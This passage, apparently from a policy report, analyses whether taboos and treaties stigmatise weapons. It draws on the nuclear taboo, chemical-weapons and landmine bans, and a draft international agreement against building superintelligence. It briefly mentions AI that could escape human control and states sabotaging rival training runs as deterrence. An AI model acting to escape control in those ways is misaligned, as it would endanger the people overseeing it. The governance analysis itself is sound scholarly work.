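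By the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. President Bush privately decided in December 1990 that he would not use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. When asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell told the defence secretary not even to think about them. The administration nevertheless hinted to Iraq that it might use nuclear weapons, and American and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand of them.

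The coalition had ample conventional forces, but Tannenwald replies that the United States had such good conventional weapons partly because it had spent decades looking for alternatives to nuclear weapons, which it felt unable to use. This is probably partly right, but the United States also had other reasons to improve its conventional weapons, since it expected to fight conventional wars.

All four cases are American, and Tannenwald admits that a norm may work more easily in a democracy with a free press. The evidence from other countries is thinner. The Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using its nuclear weapons. The historian Avner Cohen argues that Israeli leaders were reluctant to consider using nuclear weapons in 1967 and 1973 partly because of the taboo. Pakistan, which has weaker conventional forces than India, rejected India's proposal that both countries promise not to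 use nuclear weapons first.

### Using the bomb and owning it

Nuclear arsenals grew along with the taboo, reaching nearly 70,000 weapons worldwide at the height of the arms race in the 1980s, according to Tannenwald. Dulles complained as early as 1953 about the vast sums going into "weapons we cannot use". Most governments resolved this contradiction through deterrence, since a weapon can be valuable for frightening an enemy even if its owner never intends to fire it. The NPT let five states keep their weapons for the time being, and doing so did not make those states disreputable.

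After condemning nuclear weapons as immoral for years, India tested its own in 1998 and announced the next year that it would never use them first. It also accused the older nuclear powers of trying to make first use legitimate. India was claiming to be a better kind of nuclear power, one that owned the bomb but kept the taboo. That claim was coherent because the taboo covers only use. No government could claim to be a responsible owner of chemical weapons once the Chemical Weapons Convention had outlawed possessing them.

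In some cases the stigma did extend to making new weapons. In 1977–78 the US government proposed a neutron bomb, which would kill mainly by radiation and do less damage by blast and heat. It was hardly less humane than the warheads already in the arsenal, but public outcry led President Carter not to build it. The United States also gave up plans to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering and industry. Tannenwald quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought the decisive argument against these plans was that they would get the world used to nuclear explosions, although doubts about cost, feasibility and pollution mattered too.

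These are the closest nuclear parallels to a stigma on building superintelligence, but they are imperfect. People objected to the neutron bomb because it would make nuclear war seem more acceptable, so the stigma on building it came from the stigma on using it. There is no existing taboo on using superintelligence that could support a ban on building it in the same way.

### A taboo or a tradition?

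Deterrence is a good explanation of why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other from the late 1950s onwards, when each could destroy the other's cities. Tannenwald doesn't dispute this, but she adds Britain's 1982 war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands to the list of wars against countries without the bomb. Argentina had attacked a nuclear power, as China had in Korea and North Vietnam had later. She suggests that such governments may have been bolder because they expected the taboo to protect them.

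T. V. Paul's "tradition" of non-use is a more serious rival because it covers these cases too. A leader who fears for the country's reputation will hold back against Argentina as well as Russia. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes a similar argument but puts more weight on the fear of setting a precedent. He thinks leaders refrain because they don't want others to use nuclear weapons later, and that calling this a taboo adds a moral feeling the explanation doesn't need.

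Tannenwald replies that leaders talked about non-use as a matter of right and wrong, and felt an obligation, rather than treating it as a sensible habit. She also uses one of Sagan's own distinctions against him, that a single violation easily disrupts a tradition but a taboo can survive one. She points out that the sexual abuse scandals in the US Catholic Church did not weaken the taboo on abusing children. The example illustrates well what a taboo is, but the nuclear taboo may not be as robust. She accepts that its survival after a violation would depend on the circumstances and on how other governments responded.

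Tannenwald's own account of how the taboo grew allows for much of Paul's view. She writes that a taboo can develop when governments refrain for any reason, including luck and a shortage of bombs, until refraining becomes a convention and then starts to feel like a duty. On this account, a tradition is an early stage of a taboo, and different people in the same government can be at different stages. Eisenhower and Nixon fit Paul's description better, while McNamara and perhaps Truman fit Tannenwald's.

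The disagreement matters most when a violation can be kept secret, because a leader who cares only about reputation will then break the rule. Tannenwald suspects this of Nixon. Nuclear explosions are hard to hide, so the world has mostly been able to rely on concern for reputation. A company could train an AI system in a building that looks like any other data centre, so without inspections that concern would be a much weaker deterrent.

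### What Americans tell pollsters

If the taboo is a moral belief that people hold whatever the consequences, researchers should be able to test for it by changing the consequences. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) did this with the American public. The polling firm YouGov supplied five groups of about 150 people each, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. In one experiment, people read a fake news story about a terrorist group in Syria that had obtained stolen Russian nuclear weapons. They then said whether they would support an American attack on the group's base, and whether they would approve of using nuclear weapons in the attack.

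The researchers varied how likely each kind of strike was to succeed. One group read that a nuclear and a conventional attack each had a 90% chance of success, while another read that the nuclear attack had the better odds. They reasoned that a real taboo shouldn't weaken easily when the advantages and drawbacks change, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think that Using Nuclear Weapons is a Taboo* (2011) explains.

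The public's willingness to use nuclear weapons rose dramatically when they gave an advantage over conventional ones. "You barely have to put a finger on the scale," one of the researchers said. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to using them. Those who did object seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might one day follow against America or its allies, which is also how Sagan explains leaders' restraint.

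With 150 people in a group, chance can move a percentage by about eight points either way, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures. The story also made the nuclear option easier to approve, because the terrorists already had nuclear weapons. Someone horrified by nuclear explosions might have approved of one in the Syrian desert to prevent another in an American city.

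Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran that presented a choice like the one Truman faced in 1945. The United States could invade and perhaps lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Some people read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports 59% approval in both versions.

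Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that this was the most shocking finding of the study. More than 40% still preferred the bomb, which would kill 100,000 Iranians, when the alternative was a diplomatic settlement instead of an invasion, according to War on the Rocks. Of those who supported the strike, 84% held Iran's leaders morally responsible, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*.

Polls about the past had suggested a much stronger taboo. Approval of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings fell from 85% just after the war to about 45% in 2015. But it is easy to regret a bombing that someone else carried out seventy years ago, because doing so requires no sacrifice. When Sagan and Valentino asked respondents to imagine a war that was still going on, with American soldiers at risk, most of the regret disappeared.

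Some people who would have chosen the invasion may still back a president who has chosen the bomb, so approving of a strike is not the same as wanting it. NSC-68, a secret American strategy paper of 1950 that Schwartz (2024) quotes, already predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while many more people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just.

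### From voters to leaders

These surveys are strong evidence that ordinary Americans do not find nuclear use unthinkable. They are weaker evidence about presidents, because respondents decide in a few minutes without hearing anyone else's arguments. In the Iran study, even the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no opinion. Washington Monthly argues that in a real crisis, foreign policy experts would speak out as soon as anyone seriously suggested such a strike, and the Korean record supports this. Truman had to deal with an alarmed British prime minister within days of a careless remark.

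Tannenwald's work suggests a similar reply. She describes the taboo as shared among governments and institutions, and she never claimed that every individual feels it. In her 1999 article, she argues that it restrains American leaders through opinion at home, opinion abroad and their own convictions. The surveys seriously weaken the case for the first, since they suggest that voters would stop objecting in just the kind of war where their objections would be needed. They have little bearing on the other two. Foreign opinion alarmed the State Department in 1950, and McNamara insisted in 1997 that his reasons had nothing to do with what the world might think.

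Direct evidence about officials is harder to get. Press and colleagues suspected that officials might not differ much from the public, but later research has found substantial gaps between the two. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of Cold War wargames played by American officials and officers, and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. These games were closer to real decisions than questionnaires are, because the players knew the subject and had to argue with one another. But the games had no real casualties, and the players' reluctance could have come from conscience, caution or not wanting to look reckless in front of colleagues.

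The surveys and the archives are broadly consistent. Together they suggest that the taboo depends mostly on governments, alliances and the professional habits of officials, and has less popular support than the protests of the 1950s would lead one to expect. Such a taboo can stay strong for decades, but it depends on who holds office. A president who dismissed the experts and didn't care about allies could probably use nuclear weapons with the support of most voters, at least at first.

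### Threats over Ukraine

On 3 January 2022 Russia joined the four other recognised nuclear-weapon states in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Seven weeks later it invaded Ukraine, and President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. MacDonald (2022), in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, argues that such threats don't break the taboo but "eat away at its foundation", because they make it normal to talk about using nuclear weapons. She takes some comfort from the fact that the United States did not raise its nuclear alert level and postponed a missile test.

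MacDonald's argument is reasonable, but a nuclear threat also relies on the horror it is supposed to erode. If people thought of a nuclear weapon as just a bigger bomb, threatening to use one would have frightened Western governments much less. Threats that nobody condemned would be a more worrying sign.

Russia's conduct is better evidence of a taboo's strength than its language. In the autumn of 2022 its army retreated from most of the Kharkiv region and then from the city of Kherson. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon to prevent either defeat, even though Ukraine had none to retaliate with. A taboo could explain this restraint, but so could other considerations. NATO might have joined the war, China and India might have turned against Russia, and a small nuclear weapon might not have stopped a dispersed army. There are no Russian records available, like Eisenhower's minutes, to show which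 of these mattered. In November 2024 Putin approved a new doctrine that widened the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, including an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support.

The American attack on Iran in June 2025 tests the taboo differently, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and its enrichment plant at Fordow lay deep inside a mountain. A nuclear weapon would have been an obvious tool for destroying the plant, but the United States used conventional bombs weighing about 13 tonnes each, which it had developed for such targets. For Tannenwald, the taboo would be part of the reason these bombs exist. Press and colleagues could answer that the president had a conventional weapon he expected to work, and that their respondents were also much less interested in the nuclear option when the conventional one was just as good.

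## What does a ban that binds every state add to stigma?

Nuclear and chemical weapons both carry a taboo on use, but only chemical weapons carry a stigma on possession that reaches the strongest states. They are also the ones that states have renounced on equal terms. When the United States bombed Fordow with conventional weapons, nobody treated its thousands of nuclear weapons as news. If it had announced that it also kept a few tonnes of sarin in reserve, there would have been a scandal, even if it had promised never to use it.

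Supporters of a universal ban on superintelligence would like to think that the equal terms help explain the stigma. The link is plausible but hard to prove from two treaties, because nuclear weapons and gas differ in many ways besides the rules that govern them.

### How equal rules could strengthen stigma

A treaty that forbids a weapon to all its parties condemns having the weapon, while a treaty with exceptions condemns some governments for having what others may keep. A school's smoking rules work the same way. If the school forbids pupils to smoke while teachers smoke in the yard, pupils learn that smoking is for adults, and a pupil who smokes has broken a rule but has done nothing that respectable people don't do. If the school bans smoking for everyone, the rule condemns smoking itself.

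Smoking also loses its glamour for pupils when their teachers stop, because a cigarette no longer makes a pupil look grown up. Similarly, a state that is allowed to keep a weapon can make that weapon prestigious. If the most powerful governments all have nuclear weapons and say they need them, an ambitious government may conclude that serious countries have them.

Under the old rule, a pupil scolded for smoking could answer "you do it too". This was never a good argument, since smoking is bad for the pupil whatever the teacher does. But stigma only works if onlookers take the accuser seriously, and they may well side with the pupil. When the rule applies to teachers too, the pupil can no longer give this answer.

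A ban that binds everyone also increases the number of people who can object. Teachers who used to keep quiet for fear of looking foolish can speak up, and pupils can complain about teachers. Under a treaty with equal duties, a small state can accuse a large one of breaking a promise they both made.

### The two classes of the NPT

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify, and no other country ever can, however responsibly it behaves. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) summarizes the bargain as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons, trying to stop everyone else from getting them, and offering nuclear power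 as compensation.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude these negotiations, not just hold them. Article VI matters for stigma because it implies that the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear states are a problem to solve, and it gives diplomats from countries without the bomb a text to cite against the countries with it. But it has no deadline, so it is difficult to shame a government for breaking a promise that it can always claim to be keeping slowly. The world's stockpile has fallen to about 12,000 weapons, but all five states are modernising their remaining weapons.

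India never joined the treaty and called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Foreign Policy In Focus says the phrase reflects the perception that states with nuclear weapons are keeping them for themselves, and calls the comparison with South Africa "singularly sleazy". The phrase was effective, though. A few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, published the essay "Against Nuclear Apartheid" in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. He asked why deterrence should work for the West but not for India.

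The UN Security Council condemned the tests that June, along with Pakistan's, and recalled that under the NPT neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. This is an example of condemning the actor. The Council's five permanent members are also the only five states the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, and two of them, France and China, had tested weapons as recently as 1996. Both had since signed a treaty banning tests, so they weren't simply hypocrites, but Singh's question was still awkward for them.

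India's 1998 nuclear tests brought prestige at home. Crowds celebrated, and A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a scientist who helped lead the programme, became president in 2002. Foreign disapproval didn't last. The United States lifted most of its sanctions within a few years, and in 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to trade with India even though it still hadn't joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

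India was worried about China and Pakistan, and it would probably have wanted nuclear weapons under any treaty that failed to disarm China. The charge of nuclear apartheid gave it a respectable way to defend a decision it had other reasons to make, so this history doesn't show that unequal rules made India build the bomb.

### The Paris conference and the equal rule on gas

Arab governments tried a similar argument about gas and gained much less from it. In January 1989, after Iraq's gas attacks, 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol. Arab delegations, concerned about Israel's nuclear weapons, wanted to tie chemical disarmament to nuclear disarmament. The conference's final declaration condemned the use of chemical weapons and called for an early treaty to ban them, but did not make the ban depend on nuclear disarmament.

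It was not yet clear that the treaty would treat every country equally. In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy 98% of American chemical weapons within eight years of the treaty taking effect. The United States would keep the last 2% until every country that could make chemical weapons had joined. This was reasonable insurance against cheating, but it would have let the United States legally keep nerve gas indefinitely. Critics objected that other governments would use it as an excuse to keep some too. In May 1991 Bush dropped the condition and promised that, once the treaty was in force, the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation for a chemical attack.

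The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993. Its parties agree never to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons under any circumstances. The treaty bars reservations, which many states had attached to the Geneva Protocol. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

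These were only the declared stockpiles. Syria's declared stockpile had left the country by 2014, but investigators blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018, less than a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile.

India is a useful test because it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1997 it declared about 1,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which it had previously denied having, and by 2009 it had destroyed them. Indian diplomats now praise the Convention for not discriminating between states. About a year after declaring its chemical weapons, India celebrated its nuclear tests, and A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who helped lead them, later became president.

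The equal rule may explain part of this contrast, but gas was also of little use against a nuclear-armed China. The great powers, too, accepted equal terms on gas partly because they no longer thought they needed it, and it had been disreputable for decades. So the equal rule may be more a result of the stigma than a cause of it.

There is better evidence that the equal rule helped accusers afterwards. When President Obama threatened Syria in 2013, the United States still had about a tenth of its own chemical stockpile. This could have been embarrassing, but the United States was destroying what remained under international inspection, as the Convention required. An equal rule lets a state that still has banned weapons credibly accuse others, as long as it is visibly destroying its own.

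Equal membership also made it possible to punish Syria over Russia's objections. Russia had used its Security Council veto to end one investigation of the gas attacks. It had no veto among the members of the Convention, who voted 87 to 15 in 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Another 34 states abstained, though, so some members that had the standing to condemn Syria were unwilling to do so.

### Stigma without equality

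The nuclear taboo is the main evidence that stigma does not need equal rules. It was already restraining American leaders in the 1950s, when only three countries had the bomb and no treaty required them to give it up. Tannenwald's list of its causes, which Foreign Policy In Focus quotes from a 2010 interview, ranges from popular protest to the consciences of individual leaders, but does not include equal treaty duties.

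Unequal ownership of nuclear weapons didn't leave the taboo short of accusers either. The nonaligned states that condemned nuclear use in the General Assembly could do so without hypocrisy because they had no nuclear weapons. Inequality mostly embarrasses the states that have the weapons when they want to criticise others. So the claim that equality creates more accusers is weaker than it first appears, at least when the accusation is about use.

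Supporters of equality can fairly reply that the nuclear taboo has always been equal in one respect, since it condemns first use by the United States as much as by Pakistan. But the chemical taboo took hold even though it began as a code among "civilised" states. This inequality left a gap in the taboo, because governments cared much less when the victims were outside that group. The NPT leaves a similar gap around the five arsenals it permits. In both cases the stigma was weak where the rules made an exception but survived elsewhere.

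Most states without nuclear weapons have also kept to the NPT, even though the treaty is unfair. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties, and only four countries besides the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states are known or widely believed to have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia and also joined as states without nuclear weapons.

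Alliances, inspections and the cost of a weapons programme explain much of this. Some of it looks like stigma, since Iran has always insisted that its nuclear programme is peaceful, much as Syria denied using gas. A tiered regime can evidently stigmatize acquiring a weapon without stigmatizing the states that already have one.

Unequal terms can even make an agreement possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, compares the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The plan would eventually have bound everyone, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The openly unequal NPT succeeded because by then the superpowers could destroy each other and both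 wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

Both taboos on use formed without equal rules, so stigma on using a weapon doesn't require them. Under a tiered regime, newcomers can also be ashamed of acquiring a weapon, but neither treaty provides an example of the strongest states being ashamed of possessing one that the rules allowed them to keep. Equal rules are probably necessary for that, but they aren't sufficient. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons for every party. That gave the Soviet Union, which was a party, a reason to keep its huge germ-weapons programme secret, but it didn't stop the programme.

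Building superintelligence is more like making and possessing a weapon than using one. The countries most able to build it are also the ones a tiered regime would be most likely to exempt. If the record on weapons is any guide, an AI ban that relies on stigma needs equal rules more than the nuclear taboo has needed them.

### Equal duties and two votes

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids every party to develop superintelligence or try to, and requires each to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. The limits on training and on unmonitored chips apply equally in California, Shenzhen and anywhere else. The agreement also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, so that nobody can get around the training limits by making an old model much better.

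One clause could greatly strengthen stigma. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it treats anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation as trying to create it. Anyone who breaches a technical limit is therefore accused of something monstrous. This could also backfire, because the public may find it ridiculous to accuse a company of plotting against humanity for training a translation model slightly over the limit. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which would stigmatise individual researchers as well as states.

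The draft has an advantage over the NPT because nobody owns a superintelligence yet, so nobody would get to keep one. It would still create a milder inequality. By mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit and could keep running them, while a Kenyan company could not train a new one. This is a little like the NPT's cut-off date of 1967. But the ban does not condemn the old models, and many of them are free to download.

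The agreement distributes votes much less equally than duties. The United States and China are at first the only members of the governing council, and each has a veto there. They appoint the head of the technical body that runs the inspections, and they can block its decisions. The two countries can amend the agreement between themselves, while other parties may only make recommendations. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need an American inspector and a Chinese inspector on the premises, and written approval from both.

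Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who holds power over AI, and that a small council can act quickly. The arrangement may also help catch cheats, since each country would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned. The Chinese government, for example, would be especially eager to search American data centres for violations.

This arrangement is worse for condemning cheats. A party that suspects a secret project can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of the suspected site. The inspection needs the approval of both council members, China and the United States, so either could block a search of its own sites. The council also decides whether a party has violated the agreement. As drafted, this would presumably need both votes too, so if China or the United States were the violator, other countries could complain but could not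 obtain an official finding.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, although governments have so far been reluctant to use the procedure. Scher and colleagues model their council on what they call the NPT's Board of Governors. They presumably mean the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but that board has 35 members and none has a veto.

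Scher and colleagues do raise fairness once. They would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centres, but admit that this could hurt the agreement if people saw it as unfair. The vetoes seem a bigger problem. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, warn that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would lock in the lead of two countries, which could later agree to raise the limits for themselves.

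Equal duties probably matter more for stigma than equal votes, because people are ashamed of doing what a rule forbids and seldom ask who voted for it. Unequal votes become a problem when a country with a veto breaks the rule, since it could block a finding against itself. A fairly easy fix would be to let all parties vote on whether a violation had occurred, and let the council set the technical limits.

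### A regime for "rational actors"

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and that a treaty nobody can verify would be ineffective. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If China believed that an American project was about to give the United States permanent dominance, or to escape human control, it could corrupt the training run, attack the data centre's power supply or, at the extreme, fire missiles at the data centre. The United States could do the same to China.

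The tiers apply to AI short of superintelligence. They don't permit anyone to build superintelligence itself, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will postpone. The great powers would go on developing AI for their economies and armed forces, while keeping advanced chips and dangerous systems away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend treating the chips like enriched uranium, and argue that destabilising capabilities must be restricted to "rational actors".

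As a basis for stigma, this has most of the weaknesses of the NPT. It condemns some holders for their character and leaves others to decide who counts as rational, so Singh's 1998 question would come up immediately. It also makes superintelligence sound magnificent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, which may be a good reason to fear such a country but is also a good reason to want to become one.

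Scher takes the opposite view in his talk, arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owners along with everyone else, so nobody could really have one in the way that countries have bombs. If governments believed this, a licensed holder would look more like a fool than a great power, and unequal rules would do less to make superintelligence prestigious. Governments would also need to believe that misalignment was likely, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

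Hendrycks and colleagues also draw a selective lesson from the weapons treaties. They correctly write that great powers have long denied chemical weapons to terrorists, but those powers also agreed to destroy their own. The paper likewise presents the NPT as a way of keeping nuclear material from terrorists, although most of the treaty is about which states may have nuclear weapons.

Their strategy doesn't depend on shame, though. The threat of sabotage could deter even a government that feels none, because it could lose a data centre that cost billions. Stigma would matter more where a rival had failed to notice the project. For such cases, the draft by Scher and colleagues relies partly on whistleblowers and offers them asylum. An engineer on a secret project is more likely to report it if she thinks that no country should be building superintelligence. If she has learned that it is dangerous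 only in the wrong hands, she may well trust her own country with it.

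## Do bans that powerful states refuse to join still change their behaviour?

A ban with equal rules for all countries binds only the governments that accept it, and the most powerful governments often refuse. Campaigners against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons worked with willing governments to write a complete ban on each weapon without waiting for the rest, and hoped that shame would eventually restrain those that stayed outside. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not joined any of the three treaties.

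### How shame could reach a government that hasn't signed

The first of these treaties, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, the kind that a footstep sets off. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign for the ban, points out in Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that armies had been laying mines since the American Civil War. She credits the ban to small and middle powers working in partnership with civil society.

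Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, argues that campaigners against landmines changed how governments understood their own security interests. They publicised what mines did to farmers and children, and linked mines to things people already condemned, including poison gas. They also reversed the burden of proof, so critics no longer had to show that mines were unlawful. Generals had to explain why they needed them, and many had no good answer.

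This explains why governments signed, but not the behaviour of those that stayed out. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a widely supported treaty changes what people expect of every government, so outsiders start to justify themselves by its standards and move their policies towards it without joining.

Condemnation can also fail or backfire. In 2014, the Danish political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen described three ways states manage stigma. West Germany accepted the disgrace of the Nazi past and made atonement part of its foreign policy. When other EU governments shunned Austria in 2000 for letting a far-right party into government, Austria agreed that racism was shameful but denied that the label fit. Cuba treated American hostility as an honour and the United States as the real offender. Condemning a government like Cuba's may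 strengthen it at home, so campaigners need to know whose good opinion their target wants.

### What changed outside the landmine treaty

By October 2025 the convention banning antipersonnel mines had 166 parties and 31 states remained outside it, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the yearly survey by the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Four of those 31, Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, had stopped making the mines. Another twelve were still listed as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing them. The other eight were listed because they had never promised to stop permanently.

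Wartime use has changed least. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the survey began in 1999, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. ICBL-CMC also cite reports of new mines along the borders of Iran and North Korea.

American policy on landmines shows how hard it is to tell whether stigma or convenience changed a state's behaviour. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused that decision, although the early campaign may have. It refused to sign in 1997 largely because it wanted mines for the defence of South Korea. President Biden's policy of 2022 promised not to help anyone do what the Ottawa Convention forbids, except on the Korean Peninsula. The policy defined American duties by a treaty the United States had refused, as Bower would expect of a non-party. But the United States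 was giving up mines where it had better weapons and keeping them in the one place where it thought they mattered, and a government that felt no shame might have done the same.

The United States' delay in sending Ukraine antipersonnel mines is better evidence of shame. It supplied anti-tank mines for some time before it first sent antipersonnel mines in November 2024. Ukraine could have used both, so the delay looks like real restraint, although Ukraine was the one that went without the mines. The restraint didn't last, and the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on landmines in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

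### Cluster munitions in Ukraine

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets. Some don't explode on landing and lie in fields like mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans them for the more than one hundred states that have joined it.

At first the ban on cluster munitions seemed to affect states that had not joined it too. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, and blamed falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get sales approved. Cluster munitions were a small part of Textron's business, so giving them up cost the company little.

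In February 2022 the White House press secretary said that Russia's reported use of cluster munitions would potentially be a war crime. In July 2023 Biden began sending American cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells. Russia, Ukraine and the United States had not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Biden called the decision very difficult, and Ukraine promised in writing to keep the shells out of cities and to record where it fired them. American officials also claimed that their shells left far fewer duds than Russia's. Much like Austria, the United States accepted that scattering duds among civilians was shameful but denied doing anything comparable. Britain, Canada and Spain, all parties to the convention, said that they didn't support the use of cluster munitions, but the shipments continued.

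Stigma affected how the United States supplied the weapons and what it said about them, but did not prevent the transfer. The promises may still have spared some civilians.

A year later Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the convention, citing the threat from Russia. In March 2025 it became the first country to leave. Twelve days later, its defence minister joined those of Estonia, Latvia and Poland in recommending that their countries leave the landmine treaty as well.

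### Leaving the landmine treaty

Finland joined these four countries in withdrawing, and by 20 February 2026 all five had left the convention, the first states ever to do so. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines. Zaghloul's *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (2026) reports that Finland plans to buy a million for €100 million.

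Some of these countries' armed forces had recently thought the mines unnecessary. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces said that "far more efficient and modern weapon systems" existed. In December 2024, three months before the joint recommendation, Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. The Finnish forces had said in 2022 that they did not see mines as a critical capability. Finland's prime minister said when announcing the withdrawal that the country faced no immediate military threat.

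These assessments weaken the case that stigma restrained the five countries. If the mines were of little use, the countries gave up little by complying for years, so their compliance is weak evidence of shame. And if leaving brought only a small military gain, that was enough to outweigh whatever shame remained. The governments could answer that the war in Ukraine had changed their view of the mines' value, and that being free to lay a minefield might deter Russia even if they never laid one.

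Syria denied its gas attacks, which at least implied that gas was indefensible, whereas the five governments publicly announced and defended their plans to leave the mine treaty. They also gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires. RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* (2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, promised not to use the mines in peacetime. The law on mines still constrained these governments, but they were no longer much embarrassed to leave the treaty.

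Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, objected to the withdrawals, saying that keeping such treaties in peacetime and dropping them under threat undermines the law of war. But ICBL-CMC describe the public reaction of the treaty's other members as "relatively muted". That may be a worse sign for the norm than the withdrawals themselves, since a norm's survival depends heavily on how others respond to a breach.

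Ukraine is still a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, which doesn't let a country withdraw in the middle of a war. In April 2025 the Ukrainian government stated in capital letters that antipersonnel mines were not produced in Ukraine. Meanwhile, a group of Ukrainian volunteers was raising money on Telegram to 3D-print 10,000 of them, and mocking Amnesty International and Greenpeace. Officials still felt they had to deny production, though the volunteers evidently expected their donors to approve of it. That July the government told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow either.

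Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines. Lebanon joined the treaty in the middle of a conflict. So states sometimes accept the ban even when they face a threat, though Norway's border with Russia is short and far from most Norwegians.

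Stubb said Finland was leaving the convention because it has a long border with Russia, which never joined, and the world had seen how Russia fights. This should worry anyone who plans to ban first and shame the holdouts later, because that strategy assumes the treaty's members will gradually change the outsiders, whereas here an outsider's conduct led a member to leave.

### A nuclear ban with no nuclear powers

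The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) applies the strategy to nuclear weapons, the hardest case. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, which bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using and threatening to use these weapons. It is meant to remove the respectability that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) leaves to the nuclear arsenals of five states.

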